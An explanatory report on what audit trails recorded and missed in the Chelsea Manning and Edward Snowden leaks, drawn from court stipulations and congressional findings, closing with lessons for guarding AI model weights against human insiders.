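# What audit trails revealed in major government insider leaks, and what that means for guarding AI model weights

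## What is an audit trail, and what can it do against an insider?

An audit trail, or audit log, is a computer system's record of who or what used it, when, and for what. Organisations keep these logs partly for routine work, such as tracing a crash or restoring a damaged file. For security, logs matter most when the threat is an insider, meaning someone who misuses access that an organisation gave them for their work. An outsider has to break in, which can leave warning signs such as a broken lock or a run of failed passwords, while an insider can log in as usual. If an analyst with permission to read a database copies all of it, the system may allow every step, and the log of ordinary use may be the only trace.

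*Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a small example of the problem. Clerks in a personnel office can all open the records they look after, but one prints far more than the others. This breaks no access rule, because those rules only determine who may open which records. A log of the printing at least gives a manager grounds to ask whether the clerk is selling personal data.

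### From a log entry to a blocked action

Suppose the analyst clicks on a document stored on a server. The server checks the account against its list of permitted readers and sends the file. If an administrator has switched on logging for that kind of event, the server also adds a line to its log. NIST recommends that the line give the time, the user ID, the program or command, and the result. The level of detail depends on the software that writes the log. An operating system may record only that someone started a database program, while the database itself can record which rows that person read. More detailed logging takes more storage and processing time, so someone has to choose in advance which events to log, and an investigator a year later will find only those events in the log.

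Recording is only one of five functions that people tend to confuse. The others are attribution, review, alerting and blocking. Suppose an office photocopier has only recording. It stores the time and length of every job, and one evening somebody copies 900 pages. Everyone on the floor uses the same code, so the entry can't be attributed to one person. Nobody reviews the figures before the quarterly bill arrives. The copier doesn't alert a manager that night or block the job, so all 900 pages are printed.

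Attribution means tying a logged action to one person, not just to a machine or network address. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US government manual, sets the standard that audit data must be detailed enough to trace an event to a specific individual or process. A user ID alone may not meet this standard, because colleagues share passwords and leave screens unlocked. The time of an entry can help to show whether the account's owner was typing, but only if the investigator can compare it with another record, such as a shift rota or door log.

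Review means that a person examines the log. Some organisations keep logs as what NIST calls "insurance" and read them only after something goes wrong. Others check them every day or every week. NIST's bulletin warns that even a well-designed log has limited value without timely review, and that reviewers must know what normal activity looks like before they can recognise unusual activity.

No one can read every log entry on a large system as it arrives, so software alerts a reviewer when logged activity matches a rule or departs from a normal pattern. A rule might flag repeated failed log-ins, and a pattern-based alert might flag a user who normally starts at nine but one day logs in at 4:30 a.m. The log-in rule is of little use against insiders, who already know their passwords, and in 1997 NIST described real-time detection as aimed mainly at outsiders. Pattern-based alerts are better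 suited to detecting insiders, but they also flag employees who start early to meet a deadline. Reviewers have to investigate each alert, so a system that produces too many uses up their time on innocent people.

A log by itself cannot block an action. Blocking requires other controls, such as permissions, a cap on how much data can leave a network, or a rule that a second person must take part.

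### Four jobs for a log

An organisation can want four separate things from its logs. One is deterrence, which means that people hold back because they expect to be caught and punished. NIST assumes that users are less likely to get round the rules if they know the system records their actions. That is plausible, but the bulletin offers no data to support it. Deterrence also depends on how effective people believe the log is, and they may overestimate or underestimate it.

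An audit trail can also help catch an insider who is still copying, or at least before the material has left the building. This is the most demanding use because it requires an alert or a prompt review, and then someone with the authority to act on it.

After a leak, logs can also identify the person responsible (attribution) and help investigators work out exactly what the insider copied (scoping). Investigators can do the scoping months later, provided that the log recorded the right events and nobody has tampered with it since. To guard against tampering, NIST recommends strict limits on who can open the logs, along with digital signatures or write-once storage.

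The official definition of an audit trail mainly emphasizes the last of these jobs. NIST's glossary defines it as a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct and examine a sequence of events. A log could fully meet that definition without ever raising an alarm. Manning's case, Snowden's and the later leaks can each be judged by how far the logs did each of the four jobs, and the answers may differ.

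### Manning and Snowden

Chelsea Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst who served in Iraq with the 10th Mountain Division. In early 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of documents, including diplomatic cables and military incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked material. She also gave it a video of a 2007 airstrike in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees and others. She was caught because an acquaintance, a convicted hacker called Adrian Lamo, reported her. Lamo testified at her pre-trial hearing that she had confessed to him in an encrypted online chat, according to Courthouse News' *Witness Ties Bradley Manning to Wikileaks*. He gave the chat to law enforcement, and she was arrested in May 2010. In 2013 a military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, but convicted her of most of the others,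 including violations of the Espionage Act, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May. Court papers from the time use the name Bradley Manning.

Edward Snowden was a systems administrator, which made him a privileged user, someone with more rights on a system than ordinary users have. From 2009 he worked mostly on contracts for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, and in spring 2012 he moved to its site in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012 and eventually removed more than 1.5 million classified documents. Journalists published only a small part of these. Their stories revealed, among other things, the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and PRISM,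 a programme for obtaining communications from internet companies. In May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed treatment for epilepsy, then flew to Hong Kong. *The Guardian* named him as its source on 9 June, at his request, and he reached Russia two weeks later. US prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act, but no American court has tried him, and Russia gave him citizenship in 2022.

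An informant identified one leaker, and the other identified himself. The logs became useful later, as evidence of what each had taken.

People still disagree about whether to call Manning and Snowden whistleblowers. Manning's supporters say she was one because she showed the public how the wars were being fought. In a letter that prosecutors had read into the record, she wrote of "removing the fog of war". Snowden's supporters can point to the results of his leaks. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress then ended it.

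Others see Snowden's leak as a betrayal of trust. The House Intelligence Committee's senior Republican and senior Democrat both condemned him in a December 2016 statement, and the Democrat, Adam Schiff, rejected the whistleblower label. The committee's review found that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy. It found no sign that he had raised concerns about surveillance with any oversight official, and it noted that he began downloading eight months before the congressional testimony he later called his breaking point. These points are serious, but the committee did not interview Snowden or his colleagues. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The two sides also disagree partly because they define "whistleblower" differently. The committee used a legal definition, under which publishing classified information does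 not make someone a whistleblower, while his defenders use the everyday sense.

### The networks they used

Three classified networks recur in these cases. SIPRNet is the US military's network for material classified up to Secret, and the State Department uses it too. JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence between agencies. NSANet is the NSA's internal network.

Many more people could read material on such networks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official commission on the attacks concluded that different agencies had information about parts of the plot, but nobody had put it together. It urged the government to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of sharing. One result was that an analyst at a base in Iraq could read cables from American embassies worldwide. There were good reasons for sharing more widely, but it also meant that many more people could copy the material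 without breaking in.

### Two-person control

If a log cannot stop an authorised user, a second person might. Two-person control, usually associated with nuclear missiles, means that nobody can complete a sensitive action unless a second authorised person takes part. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories, traces the rule to older commercial concerns. In 1855 a British railway carried gold towards Paris in safes with two different locks, and it kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves stole the gold anyway, after a railway employee gave them a wax impression of one key and they made their own impression of the other, which a second employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

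The nuclear version followed about a century later. *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the "two-man rule" for firing nuclear weapons to the late 1950s. The earliest nuclear document that Pedersen found is a memorandum from President Kennedy in June 1962. Its attachment lists the dangers that locks on the weapons should guard against, beginning with "an individual psychotic". For some of those locks, two men each set half of the code. Later Air Force instructions created "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon, and required each person inside to be able to recognise an incorrect or unlawful act. NIST's definition of *two-person control* includes the same requirement.

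In the late 1960s, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Soviet Union cryptographic keys, the secret settings that let a machine scramble and unscramble messages. His job included destroying expired keys, and he copied them first. He later recruited others, and the ring lasted until his arrest in May 1985. The Navy already required two people to be present when anyone destroyed secret documents. That June, The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported that the Navy had responded by ordering commanders to enforce this rule strictly and announcing cuts in the number of people with security clearances, who made up nearly 900,000 of the department's one million. In November, *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns* (Guidry, 1985) reported that a Pentagon commission had found that the armed services formally monitored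 the reliability of people with access to nuclear weapons but had no special criteria for those who handled codes. A 1988 decision put new emphasis on two-person control of keys, and the Navy's rules came to require two authorised people to be present at all times when anyone handled them.

The idea also applies to computers. Pedersen describes an experimental system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators separately make the same change on copies of the same machine. If the changes differ, the system discards them. The researchers asked volunteers to plant hidden ways into the system, and it caught every attempt because no two volunteers chose the same method. Two administrators who agreed on a method beforehand would have got past the check, much as the railway thieves did.

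### Model weights

AI companies now face the same problem with model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. A company can spend enormous sums producing the weights, and if a copy gets out, the company cannot retrieve it or control how others use it.

Some staff need access to model weights, or to the machines that store them, to do their jobs. A researcher who loads a model for an experiment is roughly in Manning's position, that of an ordinary user with broad read access. An engineer who administers the storage is closer to Snowden, who was a system administrator.

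## What did the logs record when Manning copied files?

Manning copied files from several separate systems on SIPRNet, and the offices that ran them had each set up logging for their own purposes. There were plenty of logs, although eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* reported that security experts had asked why the military lacked automated monitoring "or even logs of user activity". Most of the logs recorded machines rather than people, and staff mainly used them to check whether the systems were working.

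The most detailed account of these logs comes from Manning's court-martial in 2013. For many of the technical witnesses, prosecutors, defence lawyers and Manning signed a "stipulation of expected testimony", a written agreement on what the witness would say in court. These stipulations did not establish that the testimony was true, and no lawyer cross-examined the witnesses on it. Still, most of the witnesses had built the systems, run them or collected the evidence themselves.

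The table gives the position in 2009 and 2010. An IP address is the number that identifies a computer on a network.

| System | What it recorded when someone read or copied a file | Did it name the reader? | Who checked the log, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDNE, the database of war reports | Nothing; it recorded only who created reports | No | No log of readers existed |
| Intelink, a search service | IP address, time, search terms, page | No, only a machine | Its own team, at least weekly, to see that the system was writing the log properly |
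| State Department cable server | IP address, time, item, browser | No, only a machine | Staff, about once a quarter, typically to count the organisations using it |
| State Department firewall | IP address, time, destination, whether it let the connection through | No, only a machine | Network staff, daily, to see that logging worked |
| Central Command SharePoint site | Time and document, but no outside IP address | No, not even a machine | No routine review mentioned |
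| CENTAUR, a record of network traffic | Both IP addresses, time, amount of data | No, only a machine | Analysts, to plan capacity and look for viruses and other threats |
| Army counterintelligence website | IP address and file activity | No, only a machine | No routine review mentioned |
| WIRe, a CIA website | Username, IP address, time, document | Yes, with one exception | No routine review mentioned |

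### Dating a copy that nobody logged

The Combined Information Data Network Exchange (CIDNE) held the military's reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Many were short summaries of a single event, such as a roadside bomb, giving the time, the place and the people involved. Patrick Hoeffel, a software engineer who helped develop CIDNE, explained in his *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) that its designers wanted the data to reach as many people as possible. Users could access it from seven classified networks and browse as guests. The database recorded who wrote reports, but it "did not record who looked at the data", either by name or by IP address.

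WikiLeaks published the Afghan reports in July 2010. In August, a task force at the Defense Intelligence Agency asked Hoeffel to confirm that they came from CIDNE. CIDNE gives every report a unique report key, so he used software to compare the keys in the leaked files with those in the database, and they were identical. He also worked out when someone had copied the reports.

People kept updating reports after filing them, and CIDNE stored the time of each update. The leaked copy included only the updates made before it was exported. To find out when that happened, Hoeffel looked for the last update that appeared in the copy and the first one that did not. Someone must have made the copy between those two times.

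For the Afghan data, the last update to appear in the leak was from 11:51:30 GMT on 7 January 2010, and the first one missing was from 11:52:27, which left a window of 57 seconds. For the Iraq data, which he examined in November 2010 after WikiLeaks had published it, the two times were 04:39:13 and 04:54:04 local time on 3 January, a window of 14 minutes and 51 seconds. The width of each window depends only on how soon somebody happened to update another report, not on how long the copying took.

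The windows probably don't cover all of the copying. CIDNE exported only one month of reports at a time, so copying several years of them required many exports. Hoeffel wrote that the 57 seconds dated "the last of" the Afghan data. Older reports that nobody was still updating would provide much less evidence of when someone exported them.

This method can't identify the person who made the copy, because it relies only on the times when reports were updated. Any CIDNE user who exported the data in those 57 seconds would have produced the same file. To identify the person, investigators needed some other record, such as a file on a suspect's own computer.

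Hoeffel's stipulation, which both sides signed, also seems to contain a mistake. It refers to "hundreds of thousands" of Afghan reports and "tens of thousands" from Iraq, but the two descriptions are almost certainly swapped. WikiLeaks published 391,832 reports from Iraq and about 77,000 from Afghanistan, and held back roughly 15,000 more Afghan ones. This doesn't affect the dating, which depends on the times of the updates.

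### Machines and usernames

Intelink worked rather like Google for classified networks. Stephen Buchanan's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) explains one line of Intelink's log in full. At 04:50:10 GMT on 29 November 2009, a computer searched for "hqda", the usual abbreviation for the Army's headquarters. The line contains the computer's IP address, the page it requested, a code showing that the request succeeded, the size of the reply and the browser version. It doesn't contain a username, because people could then search Intelink without logging in.

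The IP address belonged to one of two computers at Manning's workstation, a Dell and an Alienware. She shared both with a sergeant, Chad Madaras, according to *Witness* (Alexa O'Brien, 2011), which compiles observers' notes on the pre-trial testimony of Special Agent David Shaver. Shaver, a forensic examiner in the Army's Computer Crimes Investigative Unit, found more than 100 searches for "WikiLeaks" from the Dell between 1 December 2009 and 8 March 2010, and searches for "Iceland" from the Alienware between January and April.

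Buchanan's team reviewed the Intelink logs at least weekly during that period. He said they did so to check that the system was recording data properly, so the reviewers had no particular reason to notice what anyone searched for. A hundred searches from one desk in Iraq would have given a supervisor reason to ask about them, though they didn't prove wrongdoing. The Army's counterintelligence centre had written a report about WikiLeaks in 2008, and an intelligence analyst might have had good reason to look for it.

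That counterintelligence centre had its own website, which kept a log of IP addresses. According to Sean Chamberlin's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), the log was first requested in July 2011, about 14 months after Manning's arrest. Chamberlin, a systems administrator, found entries for both of Manning's computers, starting in November 2009.

Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, kept even less. It stored the files of an investigation into a 2009 airstrike in Farah province, Afghanistan, on a SharePoint document-sharing site. Jacob Grant's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) explains that the log gave the date and time when someone opened a document, but the only IP address in it was the server's own. As O'Brien reports, Shaver testified that the Alienware had downloaded a briefing on the airstrike at 13:12:24 on 10 April 2010. The server's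 log could supply the time but could not identify the computer. The link to the Alienware came from the machine's own index of opened files, which contained the path to the same folder.

WIRe, a CIA website on SIPRNet, required users to log in to see almost everything on it, and its log recorded the username "bradley.e.manning" with the IP address and the document viewed. Cathryn Strobl's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) describes how she could list every document that account had viewed, in order. The one exception was a set of profiles of leaders, which users could sometimes open without leaving a username. WIRe used Intelink's account system, which Intelink didn't require for ordinary searches. So SIPRNet already had a working way to log usernames in early 2010, but the other offices hadn't made people use it.

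Shared passwords could have weakened even this evidence. When a defence lawyer asked Shaver whether people in Manning's office shared theirs, he said he did not know.

### The missing months

WikiLeaks published 251,287 of the State Department's diplomatic cables, the largest set of documents in the case. The cables were stored on a server called Net-Centric Diplomacy. Albert Janek's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) describes the server's log, which he managed. The log recorded the IP address, time, item and browser for each successful request. Only three people could open it, which made tampering less likely. In principle, investigators could have used the log to list every cable that Manning's computers had fetched.

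On 15 June 2010 two Army agents went to the State Department and copied the log. They got the entries for January to June 2009 and for 30 April to 15 June 2010. In Kirk Ellis's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013), one of the agents said the ten months in between were missing because of an "electronic recording gap". Shaver blamed a problem with the server. Staff usually looked at this log about once a quarter, so they should have had around three chances to notice that it had stopped, but neither stipulation mentions anyone noticing. Janek believed that the database had worked as designed throughout his year there.

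The main download took place in late March and early April 2010, during the gap, so investigators had to rely on two cruder records. One was the log of the State Department's firewall, which controlled connections between SIPRNet and the cable server. The other was CENTAUR, the Defense Information Systems Agency's record of traffic across military networks.

The firewall log recorded each connection but not which cable the user opened. O'Brien's compilation includes daily figures that prosecutors displayed in 2011. Manning's computers made 52,135 connections to the cable server on 28 March, 77,573 on 31 March and 95,057 on 9 April. They made around 800,000 in total from March to May, though the notes are inconsistent about which of the two computers made the connections. There were about three connections for every cable that WikiLeaks published, so one connection can't be counted as one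 cable.

CENTAUR logged 2,677 megabytes of traffic on 30 March and 2,217 on 31 March, and Shaver put the total over three months at 11.2 gigabytes. The five largest entries in the observers' notes, all from 29 March to 1 April, account for about 9.8 gigabytes of that. Yet the firewall logged as many connections on 5, 8 and 9 April as it had at the end of March. The later files may have been smaller, or CENTAUR may have missed some of the traffic.

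Some evidence supports the second explanation. At the trial in June 2013, Shaver testified that there were significant gaps in the logs, probably because of CENTAUR failures, according to *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables* (Fuller, 2013), a report for Manning's support network. However, James Downey, who managed the programme that supplied the CENTAUR records, knew of no irregularities, according to his *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013). But he also said that relatively few routers on SIPRNet collected the data, and that traffic within the Iraq part of the network never passed through one. Servers in Iraq held identical copies of the Iraq war reports, so someone there could have downloaded all of them without CENTAUR recording it.

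At the trial, Shaver gave a higher daily figure of 149,000 connections, according to both Fuller and Courthouse News. That is an average of 1.7 a second for 24 hours. The judge, Colonel Denise Lind, asked whether a person could do that without software. "Maybe if they were really dedicated, ma'am," Shaver replied. He accepted that the number might include failed attempts. It is well above the highest figure that observers wrote down in 2011, so it may come from a different log or from a day they missed.

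The firewall evidence survived partly by luck. When the log was full, the system overwrote the oldest entries, according to the *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) of Gerald Mundy, who had managed the firewalls. Mundy gave this as a reason to trust the log, because it never stopped recording. But it also gave investigators a limited, unknown time to collect it. They had copied the server log in June. The firewall entries they needed were still there when Ronald Rock collected that log on 14 October, six months after the main download, according to his own *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013).

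The evidence for May 2010 was much better because the cable server was logging again. Shaver could see that the Alienware computer had downloaded a large number of files with Wget, a free program that fetches web pages automatically.

### The tip and the seized computers

Mark Mander, the lead Army investigator, testified that the investigation began with an email about a possible leak by a military intelligence analyst (O'Brien, 2013, *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013*). The information came from Adrian Lamo, the hacker Manning had confided in, and not from any of these logs. By then she had been copying files for months.

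In February 2010, WikiLeaks published a cable from the embassy in Reykjavik, and Mander said that the State Department was investigating that leak before the Army became involved. Nothing in his testimony suggests that this investigation had led to Manning. The cable server's log was the obvious place to check which computers had opened the cable, but the missing ten months included February.

CENTAUR contained signs of the download while it was happening. Downey said it would not alert anyone automatically, and that analysts had to write scripts to search it for suspicious activity. His agency also had detection tools that could alert an analyst almost immediately, for example when a computer contacted a known source of malicious software. Manning's computer, however, was contacting an official website she had permission to use. The volume was unusual, but Downey's account doesn't include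 any detection rule based on volume.

After the arrest, investigators asked the offices that ran these systems for records, in most cases by giving the IP addresses of Manning's two computers. Their task was much easier because Lamo had already named Manning, so they didn't have to pick one user out of everyone on SIPRNet.

Files on the computers filled many of the gaps in the logs. Shaver found more than 10,000 cables on the Alienware, the Associated Press (2011) reported, along with a spreadsheet. One page listed 10,000 cable numbers, each beside a command to download that cable. Another listed cables from March and April 2010 and contained the number 251,288, one more than the number of cables WikiLeaks published. This evidence partly made up for the missing server log by indicating how much had been copied. On the Dell, he found over 100,000 deleted cables in a file that he couldn't date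 or connect to any user's account.

CENTAUR recorded 533 megabytes of traffic from the Guantánamo server on 7 March 2010, but the Alienware computer contained only four complete detainee assessments. An examiner therefore reconstructed the download commands, ran them again and found that the results matched the assessments on WikiLeaks.

The best evidence about the war reports was a memory card from the home of Manning's aunt. Shaver opened an encrypted file on it with a password that another examiner had found. The file contained about 400,000 reports from Iraq and 91,000 from Afghanistan. These numbers also support the view that Hoeffel's stipulation has the two totals reversed. The Iraq file was dated 5 January 2010, two days after the window Shaver had calculated for it, and the Afghan file was dated 8 January, one day after its window. The card also held photographs of Manning, including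 a mirror self-portrait. Shaver compared the reports line by line with those on WikiLeaks and concluded that they appeared to be the source.

This evidence had weaknesses too. Shaver had examined only Manning's two classified workstations in detail and did not know how many others the office had. O'Brien adds that the rest were later destroyed, so nobody could check whether colleagues had used them in similar ways. Shaver also couldn't say who had handled the memory card on its way from Iraq. But chat logs on Manning's own laptop matched those on Lamo's computer, and together with the card they connected her to the leak far more directly than any server log did.

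### What the defence disputed

Before the trial, Manning pleaded guilty to some lesser offences, including passing the cables to someone with no right to have them. So by June 2013 the lawyers were arguing less about whether she had copied the files than about whether she had broken a rule in getting them and what she knew at the time, two questions the logs were less useful for answering.

The defence mainly argued that Manning had permission to see everything she downloaded. Charlie Wisecarver, a senior technology official at the State Department, testified that anyone with access to SIPRNet could open the cable database, and that no mechanism prevented downloading. An Army captain had sent Manning's office a link to the database in January 2010. Mundy said there was no evidence that she had used any tool to defeat the firewall. For each log, Shaver agreed that the activity he had described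 was authorised for those two computers.

Prosecutors had also charged Manning under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed authorised access to a computer, arguing that she had done so by using Wget to fetch the cables. In 2011 Shaver had said that Wget was not a standard program on military computers, as eWeek reported. Under cross-examination he agreed that it was a data-mining tool and that data mining was part of an analyst's job. O'Brien reports further trial evidence that Wget needed no administrator's rights and that no specific rule prohibited users from putting such a program on their desktop.

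Both descriptions can be true, because a program can be unusual in an office without anybody having banned it. A reviewer looking for unusual behaviour would have had enough reason to ask about the program, but a criminal court had to decide whether using it changed what Manning was allowed to do. Lind convicted her on this charge. The U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the convictions in *United States v. Manning* (2018), and Courage Foundation's *Military court rejects Chelsea Manning's appeal* reports that the judges rejected the argument that Wget had merely made permitted access faster.

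The defence also pointed out that a request in a log does not prove that anyone read the document. Prosecutors wanted to show that Manning knew America's enemies might use WikiLeaks, a risk discussed in the Army's 2008 report on WikiLeaks. The Intelink log showed one successful request for the report, on 1 December 2009. Shaver could say that someone at Manning's workstation had opened it, but not whether that person had read it. Access logs are good evidence that a file reached a computer, but much weaker evidence of what the user understood or intended.

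The logs also could not show when a file left the building. The USB ports on both of Manning's workstations were disabled, but both machines had software for writing discs, and the server logs did not track a file once it was on a disc. The timing mattered for a video connected with the Farah airstrike. Prosecutors believed she had leaked it by early January 2010 and tried to link her to Jason Katz, a laboratory employee who had a copy in December 2009. Shaver found no evidence that the two had communicated. He had also found no Farah material on the Alienware from before April. Courthouse News reported that the logs did not show when she had sent the video to WikiLeaks. Lind acquitted her on that count.

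### CIDNE adds a login

By the trial, CIDNE's developers had changed how people used it. Hoeffel said in June 2013 that guests could no longer browse, that every user had to register and log in, and that the system could now show who viewed the data. He called the login requirement recent but gave no date. He also said that people reached the war reports the same way after May 2010 as before, so the requirement did not come straight after the arrest.

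Such a log would have made Hoeffel's task in August 2010 much easier. He could have looked up which accounts had opened large numbers of reports, instead of comparing versions to find a window of time. The result would still have depended on the accounts being reliable, since users registered themselves. The military kept using the reports that Manning had leaked, and Hoeffel mentioned no new limit on how many a registered user could export.

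## What could the NSA reconstruct about Snowden's copying?

The NSA's networks logged everything that users did on ordinary workstations, according to the full version of the House Intelligence Committee's review, which the committee released in December 2016 with many passages blacked out. This contradicts the common claim that the NSA logged nothing in Snowden's case. The agency's investigators later reconstructed how Snowden had copied files, but they had much more trouble establishing which files he had taken away.

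The committee based the technical parts of its account largely on papers that the NSA wrote for it, including one from October 2014 on Snowden's methods. Snowden has never stood trial, so nobody has cross-examined the NSA's investigators the way Manning's lawyers could cross-examine the forensic examiner who analysed her computers.

### Ten months of copying

In 2012 Snowden worked for Dell as a systems administrator at the NSA's centre in Hawaii. Most of the staff had moved to a new building, but he and other technical workers stayed in the old one, an underground site called the Kunia tunnel. His duties included moving large numbers of files between internal servers.

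According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden began downloading in bulk on 12 July 2012. He used Wget, the program Manning had used, and a similar program, DownThemAll. The NSA made both available to administrators because they can fetch many files over slow or unreliable connections. Threatpost reported that Rick Ledgett, who led the NSA's task force on the leak, called the technique "scraping".

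The committee wrote that Snowden scraped everything from the pages he targeted, on the NSA's own network and on other agencies' sites. Officials had earlier told *The New York Times* that he set his software to look for particular subjects, according to TIME's February 2014 summary of the story. The difference affects how investigators can work out what was taken. An investigator who finds the list of pages can rerun a program that copies every page and get roughly the same files, but would also need to know the subjects if the program selected by subject.

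Snowden then went beyond what his job required, using his administrator access to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. Some drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another NSA job. He also asked several colleagues for their log-in credentials, which gave him access to material his own account could not open.

Borrowed credentials make attribution harder. In a February 2014 letter to Congress, described in MPR News' *NSA*, the NSA said a civilian employee had told the FBI in June 2013 that he let Snowden use his digital key. The letter said Snowden captured the password when the employee typed it in. The NSA revoked the employee's clearance in November, and he resigned in January. A military employee and a contractor also lost their access, but the letter didn't explain what they had done. Reuters had reported that "a handful" of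 people gave Snowden their log-in details, according to WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data*.

In a public question-and-answer session in January 2014, Snowden denied stealing any passwords or tricking "an army of co-workers", MPR News reported. His denial is consistent with one colleague willingly lending him a key, but it contradicts the NSA's claim about the captured password. No public evidence shows which account is correct.

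At first Snowden kept the files on his own network drive. In 2012 another administrator noticed that the drive held far more than most employees' drives and asked him what he was doing. Snowden described a task that fitted his job. The released text contains no record of anyone checking his answer.

The House Intelligence Committee's account of this episode cites an interview with an NSA lawyer, not with the administrator who asked the question, but other accounts support it. CBS News' *What 60 Minutes learned about Edward Snowden* reports Ledgett as saying that system administrators had detected the downloading and that Snowden had a good "story" when they asked about it. The Guardian's *Snowden used simple technology to mine NSA computer networks* (2014) summarises a February 2014 report in *The New York Times* that unusual activity had led officials to challenge him briefly and that he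 had talked them round. The three accounts may describe one conversation or more than one. Either way, somebody noticed the copying while it was going on, which did not happen in Manning's case.

In late March 2013 Snowden started a new job as an analyst for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, in a different building. He could now open more documents, but his new desk did not have the type of workstation he had used to take files out. So he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours. The NSA told the House Intelligence Committee that nothing in his new job required him to go there.

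These trips were arguably more suspicious than the downloads. An administrator who moves thousands of files may just be doing his job, but an analyst has no obvious innocent reason to keep returning to a former desk after hours. Someone could have spotted this by comparing log-ins or door records with a list of who worked where. The committee does not describe anyone making that comparison at the time.

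Snowden flew to Hong Kong on 19 May. His medical leave ended on 31 May, and Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day *The Guardian* published its first story from the documents. The report was about his absence from work, although he had begun copying files more than ten months earlier.

### A gap in the logs and no alert

NSA Hawaii was halfway through replacing its office computers in 2012. In late August, Snowden asked for a workstation that combined old and new equipment. Many colleagues had one, so he needed no special approval. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that this combination created a loophole. It found no evidence that the NSA knew about the weakness, but Snowden knew how the logging worked on ordinary machines.

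Nobody stopped Snowden while he was collecting the files, and the loophole doesn't explain why. He began about six weeks before he asked for the new machine, and his downloads sent large amounts of data across the network. The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but none went off, because his legitimate work also involved moving large amounts of data between servers.

Transferring hundreds of thousands of files might have made an ordinary analyst's traffic stand out, but bulk transfers were normal for Snowden. The committee points out that he was allowed to move data around the network but not to collect it for removal. However, the traffic looks much the same in both cases until the files leave the network.

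The NSA apparently had fairly good records of what Snowden collected but poor records of what he took away. This would explain why officials could later speak confidently about the documents he had accessed but not about the ones he had taken.

The NSA also had better monitoring software that it hadn't yet installed in Hawaii, Reuters reported in October 2013 (*NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked*, Dawn, 2013). After Manning's leak, the White House had set up a task force on protecting classified information. One of its initiatives was to monitor user activity on all the intelligence agencies' classified systems for unusual behaviour. Other government sites had begun installing such software well before Snowden joined Booz Allen. One official said that the Hawaii site lacked the bandwidth to run it comfortably. Officials said that a lack of bandwidth was also why intelligence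 agencies in general had moved more slowly than the Defense Department.

Reuters was describing the new facility, where Snowden worked only from spring 2013. According to the committee, he had started copying in the tunnel more than eight months earlier and kept going back there to remove files. The Reuters story doesn't make clear what monitoring the tunnel had. Speaking more broadly, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2014 that the Hawaii station lacked the level of security at the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, MPR News reported.

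### How the official account changed

In June 2013 an interviewer asked General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, whether he understood why the system had not "blinked red" before Snowden left Hawaii. "No, I don't," Alexander replied, according to ABC News' *NSA Chief Keith Alexander* (2013).

Unnamed officials told the Associated Press that Snowden had deleted or bypassed electronic logs, and that this had frustrated their efforts to work out what he had viewed or downloaded (CBS News, *Edward Snowden's digital maneuvers still stumping U.S. government*). A month earlier, in July, the deputy attorney general, James Cole, had assured Congress that the surveillance programmes were under "careful audit" and that officials documented and reviewed everything done under them.

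The claim about bypassing fits the loophole the House committee later described. The deletion claim has less support, since the committee's released text doesn't mention deleted logs. The deletion claim may have come from officials who did not yet understand why the records were incomplete.

The NSA sounded more confident by September, when its chief technology officer, Lonny Anderson, told NPR that the agency had "an extremely good idea" of what data Snowden had got access to and how, according to WYPR's *Officials* (2013). Three months later, however, other officials told *The New York Times* that they might never know everything he had extracted. A senior administration official said investigators had spent "hundreds and hundreds of man-hours" on the problem, according to NDTV's report on the *Times* story.

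Anderson and the officials cited by the *Times* may both have been right, because Anderson was talking about the data Snowden could reach and the officials were talking about what he had removed. The officials said they had difficulty working out what he took because the Hawaii facility lacked up-to-date software for tracking employees' activity on the network and because Snowden had used other people's passwords.

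Officials also disagreed about how skilful Snowden had been. The Associated Press's sources described "sophisticated efforts" to cover his trail, and Clapper told senators that he was "pretty skilled at staying below the radar". But according to WYPR, an official told NPR that he "wasn't that clever". TIME reported that the investigators behind the *Times*'s February 2014 story thought the NSA should easily have detected his method. The House Intelligence Committee wrote that none of his methods required advanced computer skills. The committee's view seems more reliable, because it had two years to look into the question, and the officials who first called Snowden brilliant had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to one about weak controls.

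In June 2014 Clapper told the columnist David Ignatius that Snowden might have done less damage than officials had feared: "We think that a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down" (*Snowden's impact being reassessed*, Lawrence Journal-World). Ignatius wrote that officials had pieced together a copy of the top-secret files as they stood at the time, which gave them a better idea of what Snowden might have taken.

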